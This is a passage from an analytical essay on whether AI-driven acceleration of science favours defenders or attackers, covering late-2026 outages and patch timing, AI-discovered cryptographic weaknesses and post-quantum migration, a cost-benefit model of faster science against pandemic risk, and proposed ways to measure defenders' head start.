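Urgent repairs also cause disruption. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency. The aviation agency's outage stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.

The organisations gave different explanations for their outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes a hidden defect in a network fix at Microsoft, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a faulty internal update at Apple. The director of national intelligence attributed only the NSA's outage to the PHP patches. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages had a common cause or that attackers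 were responsible.

Whether seven outages in a week are suspicious depends on how often large organisations have outages. If an average year has 50 outages of this size, independent of one another, a week with seven or more will occur about once in 300 years. If an average year has 200, about five such weeks will occur every year. Without a count of similar outages in other years, the cluster is weak evidence that the outages are linked.

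The NSA's outage shows that fast patching can cause outages, but not that the agency should have waited. Suppose that testing a patch for ten days reduces the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%, and that a successful attack does 50 times as much damage as an outage. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack in those ten days is below 0.08%. If attackers are already using a flaw, patching it quickly may be worth the risk of an occasional outage.

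### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects nearly everything people send over the internet, so a flaw in a common method matters far more than a flaw in one program. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers had used its Mythos model to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* says human experts had examined HAWK for more than two years, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in that kind of cryptography.

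HAWK was still a candidate in a competition for new standards, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the findings affected no system in use. The discovery was almost purely protective because it warned people before anyone depended on the method.

Weaknesses in methods already in use are more dangerous. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The agencies judged that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", but wanted organisations to upgrade quickly. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA wrote in a separate advisory the same day that the discoveries and the prospect of quantum computers together posed a "significant threat".

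The two messages confused many people, although they are compatible if the danger is serious but not imminent. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies still fell sharply in price. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and AI companies then coordinated their statements to calm the public.

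Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the government first, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Since two laboratories succeeded separately within months, a third might soon do the same, which would end the defenders' head start.

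Defenders already have a replacement in the new quantum-resistant standards, which rest on different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses, but the standards are hard to install everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems, depending on the type of cryptography, and until 2035 for the rest.

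Late protection cannot help with messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this problem. Data are at risk if:

years they must stay secret + years until the upgrade > years until someone can break the old method

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years. If the hospital upgrades its encryption in 2035, the last records sent under the old method are safe only if nobody can break that method before 2055. If it upgrades in 2027, the old method only has to hold until 2047. The hospital can't do anything more to protect records that someone copied last year.

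The new standards also carry some risk. In late November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the type of mathematics behind some of them. The attack has no practical effect today, but Anthropic wrote that it lowered the company's long-term confidence in lattice cryptography. One precaution is to use an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. If each independently has a 5% chance of failing within a decade, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The true figure is probably higher, because an AI model that can break one may also be able to break the other.

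### Faster science as a whole

In his study of science, Clancy asks the same question about research in general. He compares the normal course of science with a one-year pause. With a pause, people miss a year of discoveries that would have made them richer and healthier. But new biological tools also become widely dangerous a year later than they otherwise would, so people live through one fewer dangerous year. His model gives less weight to the distant future, partly because the world may have changed too much by then for its assumptions to hold. His conclusions about extinction depend heavily on whose forecasts one trusts.

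A simplified version with round numbers shows where the break-even point comes from. Suppose a year of science makes everyone 0.25% richer permanently, and people value a year of life at twice a year's income. Each year, that gain is worth 0.125% of a year of life per person. An extra dangerous year that killed 0.125% of the population would cancel the gain, because those people would be missing from every later year.

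In Clancy's full model, which also counts better health, the break-even point is about 0.15%, or roughly 12 million extra deaths a year in today's population. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 together. Faster science would therefore have to cause pandemics that killed more people per year, on average, than Covid-19 did in that period before the losses outweighed the benefits.

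Extinction changes the calculation because it also removes all future generations. If faster science adds a probability *p* of extinction and its other effects are worth *B*, the break-even value of the future is *B*/*p*. On the specialists' figures, this value was 100 years of present welfare. Their estimate of *p* was 140 times the superforecasters', so the superforecasters' break-even value would be 14,000 years if the groups had differed only in that estimate. Better estimates of ordinary economic growth could not settle a disagreement that large.

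The result also depends on whether faster science speeds up protection as much as danger. If it does, people get the benefits of science earlier, with no extra period of risk. If the danger arrives a year sooner but the defence only six months sooner, they also face an extra six months of risk.

Von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques share the same knowledge, which suggests that faster science will usually advance both. We can't tell from his argument which will advance more. Buterin's defensive acceleration aims to make defensive technologies advance more than harmful ones.

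### What tips the balance

The fields differ in who adopts a new capability first, how quickly protection spreads and how much harm a single success can do.

| Field | Early adopters | Spread of protection | Effect of one harmful success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | Inventors of clean technology use AI more | Decades | Small, because emissions build up gradually |
| Software flaws | Depends on who gets access first | Days to months for each patch | Serious for one organisation, sometimes for many |
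| Cryptography | The AI companies and the US government, as far as anyone knows | From 2027 to 2035 | Permanent loss of secrecy for copied data |
| Engineered pandemics | Hard to know in advance | Months or years for a new vaccine | Possibly worldwide |

Having more protective users than harmful ones matters most in energy, where no single oil company can undo everyone else's work. It matters much less in biology. If a million people use a new tool to develop medicines and one uses it to start a pandemic, the typical use is beneficial but the total effect may not be. Saxe's point that defenders outnumber attackers is therefore more reassuring about ordinary crime than about weapons that could kill millions.

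Spreading defences quickly can make up for some of this. Suppose attackers make one attempt a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster until a defence is in place. The chance of a disaster is about 4% if the defence takes two years to spread and about 18% if it takes ten. Work on distribution, such as installing patches or building vaccine factories, may therefore reduce risk more than further discoveries do, and it rarely gives attackers anything new.

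### Measurements that would help

In energy, researchers could trace AI-related patents to the products that use them and estimate how much each product changes costs and emissions. They would also need to include unpatented uses, perhaps by asking a random sample of energy companies where they use AI. Comparing regions that adopted the same tools at different times would help separate the effect of AI from the effects of falling prices and government policy.

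Security researchers could record four dates for each serious flaw: when a defender found it, when a patch came out, when half of the affected systems had installed the patch, and when the first attack took place. If the time between the first attack and widespread patching shrinks as AI improves, defenders are gaining. Researchers would also have to count the flaws and measure the damage from attacks, since a shorter delay helps little if there are ten times as many flaws.

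A developer could measure the value of a head start before releasing a model. It would have two teams search the same programs without sharing results, one as defenders and the other as attackers. Suppose the defenders find 80 flaws, the attackers find 60, and 48 are on both lists. The defenders have found 80% of the flaws that the attackers found. If the two searches were independent, the programs contain about 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 flaws, including eight that neither team found. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely when they use the same model.

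Biology is harder, because nobody can run a realistic test of an engineered pandemic. Governments can still measure how long it takes to detect an ordinary outbreak, design a vaccine and deliver it to most of the population. If AI cuts the design stage from two months to two weeks but manufacturing and delivery still take a year, the overall delay falls by only about 11%. Repeated drills would show whether protection is getting faster, but not how quickly attackers are improving. To measure that, governments would need to test confidentially how much AI models help people with different levels of training, and repeat the tests for each new generation.
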